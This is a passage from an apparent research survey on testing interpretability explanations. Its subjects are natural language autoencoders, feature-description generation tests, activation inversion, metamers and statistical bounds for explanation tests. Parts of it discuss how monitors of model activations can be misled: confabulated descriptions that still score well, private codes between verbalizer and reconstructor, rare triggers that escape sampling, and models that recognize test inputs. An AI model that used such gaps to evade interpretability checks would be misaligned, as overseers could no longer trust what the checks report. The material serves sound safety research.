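They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model tends to end the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then rebuilt an activation from each version. The difference Δ between the two reconstructions gave a direction, which they added to the real activation:

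h_new = h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|,

where α sets the strength of the push. At strengths of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This method is closer to the tests in earlier sections. It didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently made the older Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning. They suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

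Adding the difference between two reconstructions to the activation h is an easier test to pass than replacing h. Subtraction removes any error that is the same in both reconstructions, and h still contains everything the description left out. Success is therefore evidence that the edited words correspond to something the model uses, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the description.

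The push might also have made the model more likely to write "mouse" without changing any plan. Another experiment helps with this objection because its edit did not name the answer. A system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 usually gave one even when the user asked for an odd number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token's activation, the resulting push produced more odd answers than a random push did. However, the behavior was fragile and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

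### How much of the text is true

NLA descriptions contain many confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split descriptions into claims and check them against the input text. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported 64 percent of claims about themes, compared with 28 percent of claims about named entities and 24 percent of claims about details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

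On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens.

Given these results, the researchers advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens, checking factual claims against the input, and confirming important conclusions by another method. Anthropic followed this approach when it used NLAs in safety audits. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the input, not for claims about what the model is planning or believes, which are the ones a reader most wants to check.

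In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models and found that as FVE rose, so did the share of claims that the input text contradicted or didn't support. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, this share ranged from 76 to 93 percent. Yet a language model that saw only one of these NLAs' descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

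A claim marked "unsupported" can still be correct about the activation. The word "rabbit" appears nowhere in the first line of the couplet, so a strict judge could mark a correct report of the planned rhyme as unsupported. This probably accounts for few of the errors, since many are invented names and quotations.

### Starting from false descriptions

If training for reconstruction favored true descriptions, an NLA that started with false ones should have to stop producing them to score well. Zhang and Turner (2026) tested this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used Anthropic's training code and changed only the warm-start summaries.

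In the main experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They trained one NLA on these false summaries and a control NLA on ordinary ones, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in each NLA's descriptions of 1,000 new texts. They call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because nobody knows whether it is true of the activation.

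| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended up with almost the same reconstruction score (FVE) as the control, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Training made it only slightly more truthful and made the control considerably less truthful. A high FVE is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

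Two other experiments show that training does remove some false material. In one, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence every time, but reinforcement learning eliminated it in fewer than 100 steps, or 12 percent of that stage. In the other, Claude worked praise for Carthage into the summaries, for example by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9 percent of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6 percent did. Zhang and Turner think this happened because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens. Praise for Carthage takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another. A false claim that varies with the activation can help, so training does not discourage it.

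They offer two possible reasons for the false descriptions' high score. One is that a few true details account for most of it. Even when told to make everything false, Claude nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, and earlier work had found that an explanation's final paragraph, which describes the last token, matters far more than the others. An NLA that started from final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The other is that the false claims follow a pattern. If texts about one subject tend to produce one kind of falsehood, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood.

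The experiment covered one small, old model and used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. Even the control's explanations contained far fewer plausible claims than those of the Opus 4.6 NLA, so the problem may be less severe in larger models. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61), which is further evidence that a higher reconstruction score doesn't mean more truthful explanations.

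### Why one false claim costs so little

Both of Zhang and Turner's explanations found support in Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Dingeto argues that reconstruction checks only whether a description contains enough to regenerate the activation. If "king" and "duke" lead to the same reconstruction, the score can't favor the true one. To measure how much a claim matters, Dingeto changes that claim alone and calculates

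Δ = score(original description) − score(changed description),

where the score is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

On Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. The 2 percent figure is a lower limit, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. Other evidence suggests that the general subject accounts for most of the score. Paraphrasing the description lowered the score only to 0.75, while hiding the content words lowered it to 0.04. Probes could recover few of the specific facts from the activation, so many of the verbalizer's invented details may concern facts the activation doesn't contain.

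Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories, where the facts are known exactly, and found the other way a description can score high. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, and she later juggled and found a bead. The NLA described a different story, but its description still scored 0.94.

| Claim in the description | Truth | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
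| Market | Forest | 0.10 |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 |
| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction hardly depends on the one true claim but depends on three false ones. "Paint" is the strangest case, because Dingeto took the activation from a point before the story mentioned the later activity. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, in which a false word conveys something other than its ordinary meaning. Such codes appeared in all five standard runs. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer, the code words mostly stopped mattering, but the true claims still mattered.

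Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found only small drops in FVE. That rules out codes that depend on exact wording. It is weaker evidence against codes like Dingeto's, because a paraphrase preserves a false claim. If "market" stands for "forest", then "bazaar" might also stand for "forest". An independent reconstructor is a better check than paraphrasing or translation.

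A description can also identify its activation without being accurate. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar method and found that 95.7 percent of reconstructions were closer to the original activation than to any of 999 others. Chalnev cautioned that this mostly confirms that the round trip from activation to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

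*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared the two abilities directly, using the Qwen NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor favored an activation's description over a description of another activation in all 320 comparisons. It favored the correct description over a copy with one claim made false only 60.2 percent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 usable cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The reconstructor also had an advantage that no human reader has, since it could compare each reconstruction with the real activation. Someone who wants to know whether a model is planning one thing or another needs to be able to tell apart descriptions that differ in a single claim.

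### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to requiring a single reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero. The best single guess therefore has an expected squared error of 2, the same as without the description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for a true and useful statement.

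Their alternative, Flow-NLA, replaces the reconstructor with one that learns the whole range of activations that fit a description. Like Luo and colleagues' diffusion model, it learns to remove noise from real activations, but it also uses the description. If a noisy activation could have come from either "right" or "up", the description "horizontal" identifies it as "right", so the verbalizer gets a reward for that description.

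| Unsupported or contradicted claims | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text, but most of their claims were unsupported. Flow-NLA may be more valuable for testing. A standard reconstructor returns one activation per description, but a test by sampling needs many activations that share the described properties and vary in other ways. Flow-NLA learns a distribution over such activations. Lek and colleagues use it to train the verbalizer, but a tester could also draw samples from it, run the target model on each, and check whether the model's behavior stays the same.

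### Training the model to keep facts readable

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. This improved the reward by changing how sentences packaged their claims, but an independent check found no more dependence than before. Dingeto's remedy is to change the model under study. The method, called RECAP, is a form of decodability supervision, meaning that the model trains to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. Small linear predictors try to read those facts at a certain layer, and their errors count toward the model's own loss:

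total loss = language-modeling loss + w · prediction loss,

where w sets how much the predictors matter.

In the artificial stories, this made the chosen facts fully readable by new probes and raised the language-modeling loss by only 0.001. New NLAs then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the model to keep a readable record in its activations of which ones had occurred recently. When a new NLA for this model stated one of these words, it was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. The NLA still left out much of what a probe could read, and its reconstructions depended on many false words.

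Dingeto therefore recommends checking the NLA's claims with a probe instead of trusting the text or its reconstruction score. Given a random true claim and a random false one, the probe scored the true one higher 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that replaced true words with whichever false ones least affected the reconstruction score. Choosing the words this way removed about 87 percent of the penalty for a random false word. The probe still ranked true claims above these false ones 95 percent of the time, while the probe for the ordinary model did no better than chance.

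RECAP protects only facts chosen in advance, and it gave no advantage on other words. The predictors also have to be kept during further training, since most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps without them. RECAP also has the usual limit of probes, since the model's behavior barely changed when Dingeto swapped the activations that held the chosen facts.

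## Inputs generated from explanations

When a tester writes new inputs to fit an explanation, the network produces every activation itself. The risk lies instead in the inputs, which may be unusual for the network or include only some of the cases the explanation covers.

Some researchers start from a description of a neuron or SAE feature, generate inputs that fit the description, and check whether they activate the neuron or feature. Others start from an activation, sample inputs that produce a similar activation, and take whatever those inputs share to be the activation's content.

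### Drawing what a description names

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test descriptions of neurons in image classifiers in three steps:

1. A text-to-image model draws a set of images, often 50, with the description as its prompt.
2. The classifier processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the tester records the neuron's activation on each.
3. A score compares the two sets of activations.

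They use two scores, AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD). If each generated image is paired with each control photograph, AUC is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more. Chance level is 0.5. MAD is the average activation on the generated images minus the average on the controls, divided by the controls' standard deviation. For example, if the activations are 1, 2 and 3 on three controls and 2.5 and 4 on two generated images, the generated image activates the neuron more in five of the six pairs. AUC is then 0.83, and MAD is (3.25 − 2)/0.82, or about 1.5.

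Each neuron in a classifier's output layer stands for a known class, such as "coffee mug". Kopf and colleagues checked the method on 50 of these neurons in each of four classifiers. The correct class names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49.

Kopf and colleagues then compared three automatic methods of describing neurons near the end of six networks. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96, while MILAN's were between 0.44 and 0.65, which is close to guessing. The test favored INVERT, which chooses its descriptions by their AUC, over MILAN, which often produces phrases that are hard for an image generator to draw, such as "white areas" or "nothing". Kopf and colleagues reply that people should be able to understand a description, so trouble drawing it partly reflects its quality. That is less convincing for the early layers of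 a network, where neurons often respond to simple patterns and every method scored worse.

### Writing sentences for a feature

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text, both to improve descriptions of SAE features and to score them. A language model reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a test sentence, checks how strongly the sentence activates the feature, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another sentence.

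To score the final description, a language model writes new sentences from the description alone. A sentence counts as a success if the feature's activation on some token exceeds half of the maximum in the original ten texts. The share of successes is the generative accuracy. Han and colleagues also measured predictive accuracy, the correlation between a feature's real activations on held-out text and those that a language model predicts from the description. They compared SAGE with Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions, on ten features in each of four layers of three models. These are three of the twelve results:

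| Model and layer | Generative accuracy: Neuronpedia | SAGE | Predictive accuracy: Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4b, layer 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Generative accuracy rose in all twelve cases, while predictive accuracy usually rose much less. One reason may be that SAGE's method resembles the generative test, since it revises each description based on how the sentences it writes perform.

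The test is good at catching descriptions that are too broad. Neuronpedia described one Qwen feature as detecting English negative contractions with "n't". Sentences SAGE wrote with "won't" and "don't" did not activate the feature, so SAGE narrowed the description to "can't".

The threshold also affects which descriptions do well. If a feature's maximum activation is 40, a sentence that activates it at 15 counts as a failure, although the feature is clearly active. A description of everything that activates the feature will therefore score worse than a description of only the strongest cases.

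### Why a description that is too narrow passes

Suppose a neuron detects dogs, but someone describes it as a golden retriever detector. Given that description, an image generator produces only golden retrievers. They all activate the neuron, so the description gets a perfect score, and the test can't reveal that poodles activate the neuron too.

The table shows this for an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, in which 300 show animals, 100 of those show dogs, and 10 of those show golden retrievers. Precision is the share of the photographs fitting the description that also activate the neuron. Recall is the share of the photographs activating the neuron that also fit the description. Overlap is the number of photographs that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

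| Description | Photographs that fit | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever | 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Dog | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 300 | 33% | 100% | 33% |

A generation test estimates precision, which is the same for "golden retriever" and "dog" if the neuron responds to all dogs. If it responds slightly more to golden retrievers, the wrong description, "golden retriever", even gets the higher MAD. As with the unused last digit in the even-number explanation, the test can't show that the properties specific to golden retrievers are unnecessary for activating the neuron.

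In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scores for this weakness. They started with correct labels for which inputs contain a concept, then deleted half of the positive labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In a second test, they added as many false positive labels as there were true ones to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases. To pass, a score had to drop for more than 90 percent of neurons in every version of both tests.

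Only five measures passed, including the overlap measure above and ordinary correlation. When half the labels were missing, precision dropped for 46 percent of the neurons, CoSy's version of AUC for 53 percent, and MAD for 60 percent. Recall failed in the opposite case, never dropping when the labels were too broad.

The main cause is that most concepts are rare. If one photograph in a thousand shows a dog and the labels miss half of the dogs, the missed dogs make up about 0.05 percent of the controls. The AUC of a perfect dog detector then falls from 1 to about 0.9998, a drop too small to notice.

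Better scoring can't fully solve this for generated inputs, because a prompt labels only the images generated from it. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that testers shouldn't rely on generation alone. More varied inputs don't solve it either. *SAEExplainer* (2026) prompts a language model to write diverse test sentences that cover different aspects of a feature's description and match it unambiguously. These sentences can show that a description is too broad, but showing that it is too narrow would require sentences that fall outside it.

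### Checking in both directions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how to look for both errors. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. The audit sampled 300 neurons from those with scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 percent.

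To test whether descriptions were too broad, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. The test for descriptions that were too narrow searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron, described as detecting days of the week, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

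These errors did not show up in the original scores because each score was based on ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" and a description that says "2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong, but the score drops only if one of the five random texts happens to contain "2001". If "2001" appears in one text in a thousand, the chance of this is about 0.5 percent. Generating sentences from the description would reveal the mistake almost immediately.

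When an explanation is vague, inputs generated from it may test different claims. For a neuron that supposedly detects "pizza and related food items", one generator might write about mozzarella and another about lasagna. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

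They also checked whether the neurons affected the model's answers. In the prompt "The year after 2023 is", for example, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from the same prompt with 2000, and checked whether the model answered 2001. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations worked about as often as swapping random ones. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Han and colleagues describe generative accuracy as a test of "causal validity", but it tests only how a feature responds to input, and a feature can respond to exactly the right sentences without affecting what the model writes.

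Some features are also easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. A generation test would probably give this feature a poor score however well someone understood it.

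For ordinary features, Paulo and colleagues propose detection, a two-sided check that takes less compute. A language model receives a description and a mixture of real texts, and has to pick out those that activate the feature. In their experiments, the mixture contained 100 texts that activated the feature, spread evenly from the weakest activations to the strongest, and 100 that didn't. If a feature responds to dogs in general, a description that mentions only golden retrievers would fail this check, because the model would reject the texts about poodles.

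### Strong examples and typical examples

Narrow descriptions are common partly because of which examples people and models use to write them. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a feature's strongest examples were concise and specific but missed many of the weaker ones. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range of strengths covered more but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

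Generated examples can make the narrowness worse. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) trained a language model to write text for a given direction in the activations of another model, Qwen3.6-27B. The reward was the highest cosine similarity between that direction and any activation the text produced. When the trained model wrote eight texts for each of 512 SAE features it hadn't seen in training, the best text activated the feature in 89 percent of cases, and in about 30 percent it did so more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

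When another model wrote descriptions of the feature from the generated texts, they covered only 38 percent of the real passages that activated it, compared with 71 percent for descriptions written from corpus examples. The descriptions from generated texts were better at rejecting passages that didn't activate the feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the narrow coverage to rewarding the text generator for the single best match, which doesn't encourage varied text. Choosing the most diverse of the generated texts didn't close the gap.

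Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, found a related limit for images. Seeing what most excites a unit in an image classifier helped people only slightly in predicting its response to other images. The researchers showed people examples of what excites a unit, then two copies of a photograph with different patches covered, and asked which copy would excite the unit more. People who had seen synthetic images made to excite the unit as much as possible were right 67 percent of the time, and people who had seen natural photographs did equally well. People with no examples were right 60 percent of the time.

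### When a feature stays silent

If text generated from a description fails to activate a feature, the description may be wrong, or the feature may activate on only some of the inputs that fit the description. For example, an SAE feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a sentence about algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two possibilities by leaving out the description. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked for ten more like them, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability in a million-feature SAE, most were sensitive, but 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

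Flaws in the passages rarely caused the failures. In a blind comparison, people judged 79 percent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of the passages that activated the feature. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. The study excluded features that were rare or that stopped activating when the passages were shortened. This removed most of the original sample, so the true share of features with low sensitivity could be different.

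Lookalike passages can serve as a control. If they activate the feature and passages written from the description don't, the problem is probably the description. If neither does, rewriting the description may not help. In an early trial, adding automatically generated descriptions to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

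Failures can also come from the generator. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' model failed to activate 6.5 percent of features, even with 64 attempts at each. With eight attempts at each, it failed on 29 percent of features about lists and tables but only 0.1 percent of features about topics. A language model shown real examples could write text that activated the difficult features, so suitable text existed.

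### Sampling inputs that match an activation

Activation inversion starts from an activation, whereas the methods so far need a description first. If different inputs produce nearly the same activation, that activation probably encodes the properties they all share and not the ways they differ.

*InversionView* (2024) applied this to language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but researchers had to read the samples themselves. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, extended it to models of up to 8 billion parameters and added a score. For a target activation ẑ, they define a distribution over inputs x,

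P(x; ẑ) ∝ exp(−d² / 2ε²),

where d is the distance between ẑ and the activation that x produces, and ε sets how close a match has to be. For the activation on "John is a doctor", the distribution might favor "Mary is a doctor" over "John hates apples".

Random sentences almost never match the target activation closely enough, so Luo, Zhou and Dong trained a generator for each task. Each generator is GPT-2 small with extra layers that take the target activation as input. They added noise to the activations during training because otherwise the generator memorized which input belonged to which activation and returned the original input.

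To score a proposed property, the researcher writes it as a function f that gives every input a label, such as the person's job. The feature consistency rate is the probability that a sampled input has the same label as the original:

FCR(f) = E[ 1[f(x) = f(x̂)] ],

where x̂ is the original input and x is a sample from P(x; ẑ). Suppose the original is "John is a doctor" and the four samples are "Mary is a doctor", "Alice is a doctor", "Tom is a doctor" and "John is a nurse". The consistency rate is 75 percent for the job and 25 percent for the name. For the broader property "field of work" it is 100 percent, because all four people work in medicine.

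That last figure shows a bias opposite to the one in generation tests. If f depends only on g, as the field of work depends on the job, then f agrees whenever g does, so f scores at least as high as g. A label that is the same for every input always scores 100 percent. A description can have a high consistency rate without being specific enough, or a high generative accuracy without being general enough, so the two tests would work well together.

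The consistency rate also needs a comparison with chance. In one experiment, the inputs to Gemma-2-2B contained four examples of word translation followed by a new word to translate. There were six possible language pairs but thousands of words, so random inputs would match on the language pair far more often than on the word.

The results still showed a clear sequence. The outputs of the model's attention layers began to identify the languages consistently at around layer 13 and the word at around layer 16. Copying the residual stream from one prompt into another that contains only a different word should therefore transfer the translation task at layers 13 to 15, and the original word as well at later layers. As predicted, the model tended to translate the new word after a copy from layers 13 to 15 and the original word after a later one. This is stronger evidence than the consistency rates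 alone because it shows that the model uses the information.

On the Mary-and-John task, the five heads that identified the correct name most consistently were all name movers or negative name movers from the earlier circuit. Another head carried information about the object Mary gave, such as the drink, although this information has no obvious use in choosing a name. Like probing, inversion shows only that a property is present.

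The answer also depends on ε. If ε is close to zero, the only matching input may be the original, so every property looks perfectly consistent. If ε is large, even properties the activation records will vary. Distance can also mislead because, as with reconstructions, a nearby activation can still produce different behavior.

Inversion could supply matching inputs for causal scrubbing where a dataset has none. For now this would work only for short texts, since Luo, Zhou and Dong report reliable results for inputs of a few dozen tokens, drawn from one kind of task at a time.

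### Metamers

Vision scientists have a much older version of this test, which they apply to the whole system instead of a single feature. It uses metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system can't tell apart. A mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light, because the eye has only three types of color receptor and each type responds the same way to both lights. If an explanation of vision is complete, two images that match on every property it includes should look the same.

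Freeman and Simoncelli (2011), in *Metamers of the ventral stream*, tested an explanation of peripheral vision. In their model, the visual system summarizes the texture away from the center of gaze instead of keeping every detail, and the regions it summarizes grow larger toward the edge of view. They measured these summaries in a photograph, then adjusted random noise until its summaries matched. The resulting images could be badly scrambled away from the center.

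People looked briefly at pairs of such images while keeping their eyes on the center, and tried to tell them apart. They couldn't when each region was no wider than about half its distance from the center of gaze. Cells in the visual area V2 pool information over regions that grow with distance from the center at about the same rate, so Freeman and Simoncelli concluded that the information could be lost there. This design is attractive for testing a network because it varies everything outside the explanation at once, as causal scrubbing does, and measures the effect on the system's final behavior.

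But both images in each pair were synthetic. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019) compared synthetic images with the original photographs. People could easily tell them apart at the region size that had seemed sufficient before. The regions had to be much smaller, at least as small as those in V1, an earlier visual area, before people could no longer see the difference. The difference was easier to notice in photographs of scenes than in photographs of mostly texture.

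A test that compares two synthetic images is easier to pass than one that compares a synthetic image with the original photograph, because both synthetic images can lack the same feature. Suppose people notice whether outlines are continuous, and the model omits this. Images made from noise will nearly all have broken outlines, so they will resemble each other and differ from the photograph. In the notation used earlier, agreement between g(z₁) and g(z₂) for two generated samples doesn't imply that either agrees with g(h(x)). A test of a network therefore has to compare its behavior on generated inputs with its behavior on the original. This matters more for models that can recognize artificial test inputs, which might treat all the generated inputs alike for that reason.

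Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reversed the method in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generating inputs from a network and testing whether people could recognize them. They adjusted noise until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen layer as a natural image or a recording of speech. The network gave the resulting "metamer" the same label as the original, but when the researchers matched a late layer, people often couldn't recognize the metamer as anything. This happened in many networks for both vision and hearing. Training networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs made the metamers easier to recognize, but people still recognized them less reliably than the networks did.

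Other networks often failed to recognize these stimuli too. Ignoring certain differences is useful, since a dog is still a dog in a different pose, but each network also seems to ignore differences that people and other networks don't.

In activation inversion, then, the readable samples are only some of the inputs that match the activation. Luo, Zhou and Dong's generator writes sensible sentences because it was trained on sensible sentences. If every match it finds for an activation mentions a doctor, the activation identifies doctors among sentences of that kind. An unrestricted search might find a meaningless string with nearly the same activation. The claim about doctors would still hold for ordinary text, but it wouldn't predict how the network responds to inputs designed to fool it.

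## How many samples a guarantee needs, and how rare failures escape

A tester can try only a limited number of samples, so an explanation may pass because none of them exposed its mistakes. Inputs designed to fool a network are an extreme case of this problem. Simple statistics gives an upper limit on how often an explanation that passes could be wrong.

### What it means to see no failures

Suppose a tester draws n independent samples, each consisting of an input and a replacement. A sample is a failure if the output changes when the explanation predicts that it won't. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures at all is

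(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is 5 percent when np is about 3. After n samples without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. "95 percent confidence" means that if the rate were higher than 3/n, the tester would have found a failure at least 95 percent of the time.

| Samples, all without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that the samples include a one-in-a-million trigger |
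|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

The last column concerns a trigger, a property of the input that causes behavior the explanation doesn't cover. If one input in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 samples have about a 1 percent chance of including it. A model that handles ten million requests a day would receive about ten that contain the trigger.

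These figures hold only if the samples are independent. Suppose a tester pairs each of 1,000 inputs with each of 1,000 replacements, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did in their search for worst cases, giving a million combinations. If a failure depends on a property that only one input in 10,000 has, the sample size for that failure is still 1,000, and the test has about a 10 percent chance of including such an input, however many replacements it tries.

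### The margin around a score

Most tests produce an average score instead of a count of failures. If every sample's score lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where θ̂ is the average over n samples and θ is the true average over the whole test distribution. To get a margin of ε, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

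A margin of 0.01 at 95 percent confidence requires 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,450 samples. A margin of 0.001 requires a hundred times as many.

Hoeffding's inequality often requires more samples than necessary. A tester who sees no failures needs only about 300 samples to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent. The inequality requires far more because it has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, including scores that switch randomly between 0 and 1. When an explanation almost always passes, its scores hardly vary, so a tester needs far fewer samples to estimate their average accurately.

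Both calculations also assume that the tester examines one explanation and chooses n in advance. Someone who tests 100 circuits and reports the best one has 100 chances to get a good result by luck. A standard correction divides δ by 100, which raises the requirement to about 41,500 samples per circuit.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

In practice, researchers look at results as they arrive, stop when the answer seems clear, and search harder where they find failures. Each look increases the chance that a lucky run will mislead them. Asiaee designed Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) for this way of working. The tester first declares the distributions of inputs and interventions, which fixes the average the score should estimate. CIF then produces a confidence sequence, which has one interval for every sample size. With 95 percent probability, all the intervals contain the true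 average, so the tester can check after every sample and stop at any time.

The simplest version spreads the permitted 5 percent chance of error over all possible looks. It gives the nth look a share of

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

and uses that share in Hoeffding's formula. The shares add up to δ. This makes the margin after 18,450 samples about 0.025 instead of 0.01, and it takes about 139,000 samples to reach 0.01.

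A more economical version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value m of the true average, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that m is wrong. Each new score Y multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(Y − m),

where λ is a stake that depends only on earlier scores. If m really is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore rule out any m against which the gambler has reached 20.

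Suppose m is 0.9 and an explanation has agreed with the network on every sample. With a stake of 0.5, the largest Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 agreements in a row take it past 20. The Hoeffding version needs 889 samples to reach the same conclusion. In Asiaee's experiments, betting generally reduced the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 30.

CIF also lets the tester concentrate on likely failures without changing the question. Suppose 1 percent of the declared interventions always fail and the rest never do, so the true failure rate is 1 percent. A tester who directs 30 percent of the samples at the suspicious interventions, and draws the other 70 percent as declared, will see failures 30.7 percent of the time. To correct for this, CIF multiplies each score by an importance weight,

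w = (declared probability of the intervention) / (probability of sampling it).

For the suspicious interventions, the weight w is 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033. The weighted failure rate is 0.307 × 0.033, which is again 1 percent. Since the tester still draws part of the sample as declared, no weight can be very large.

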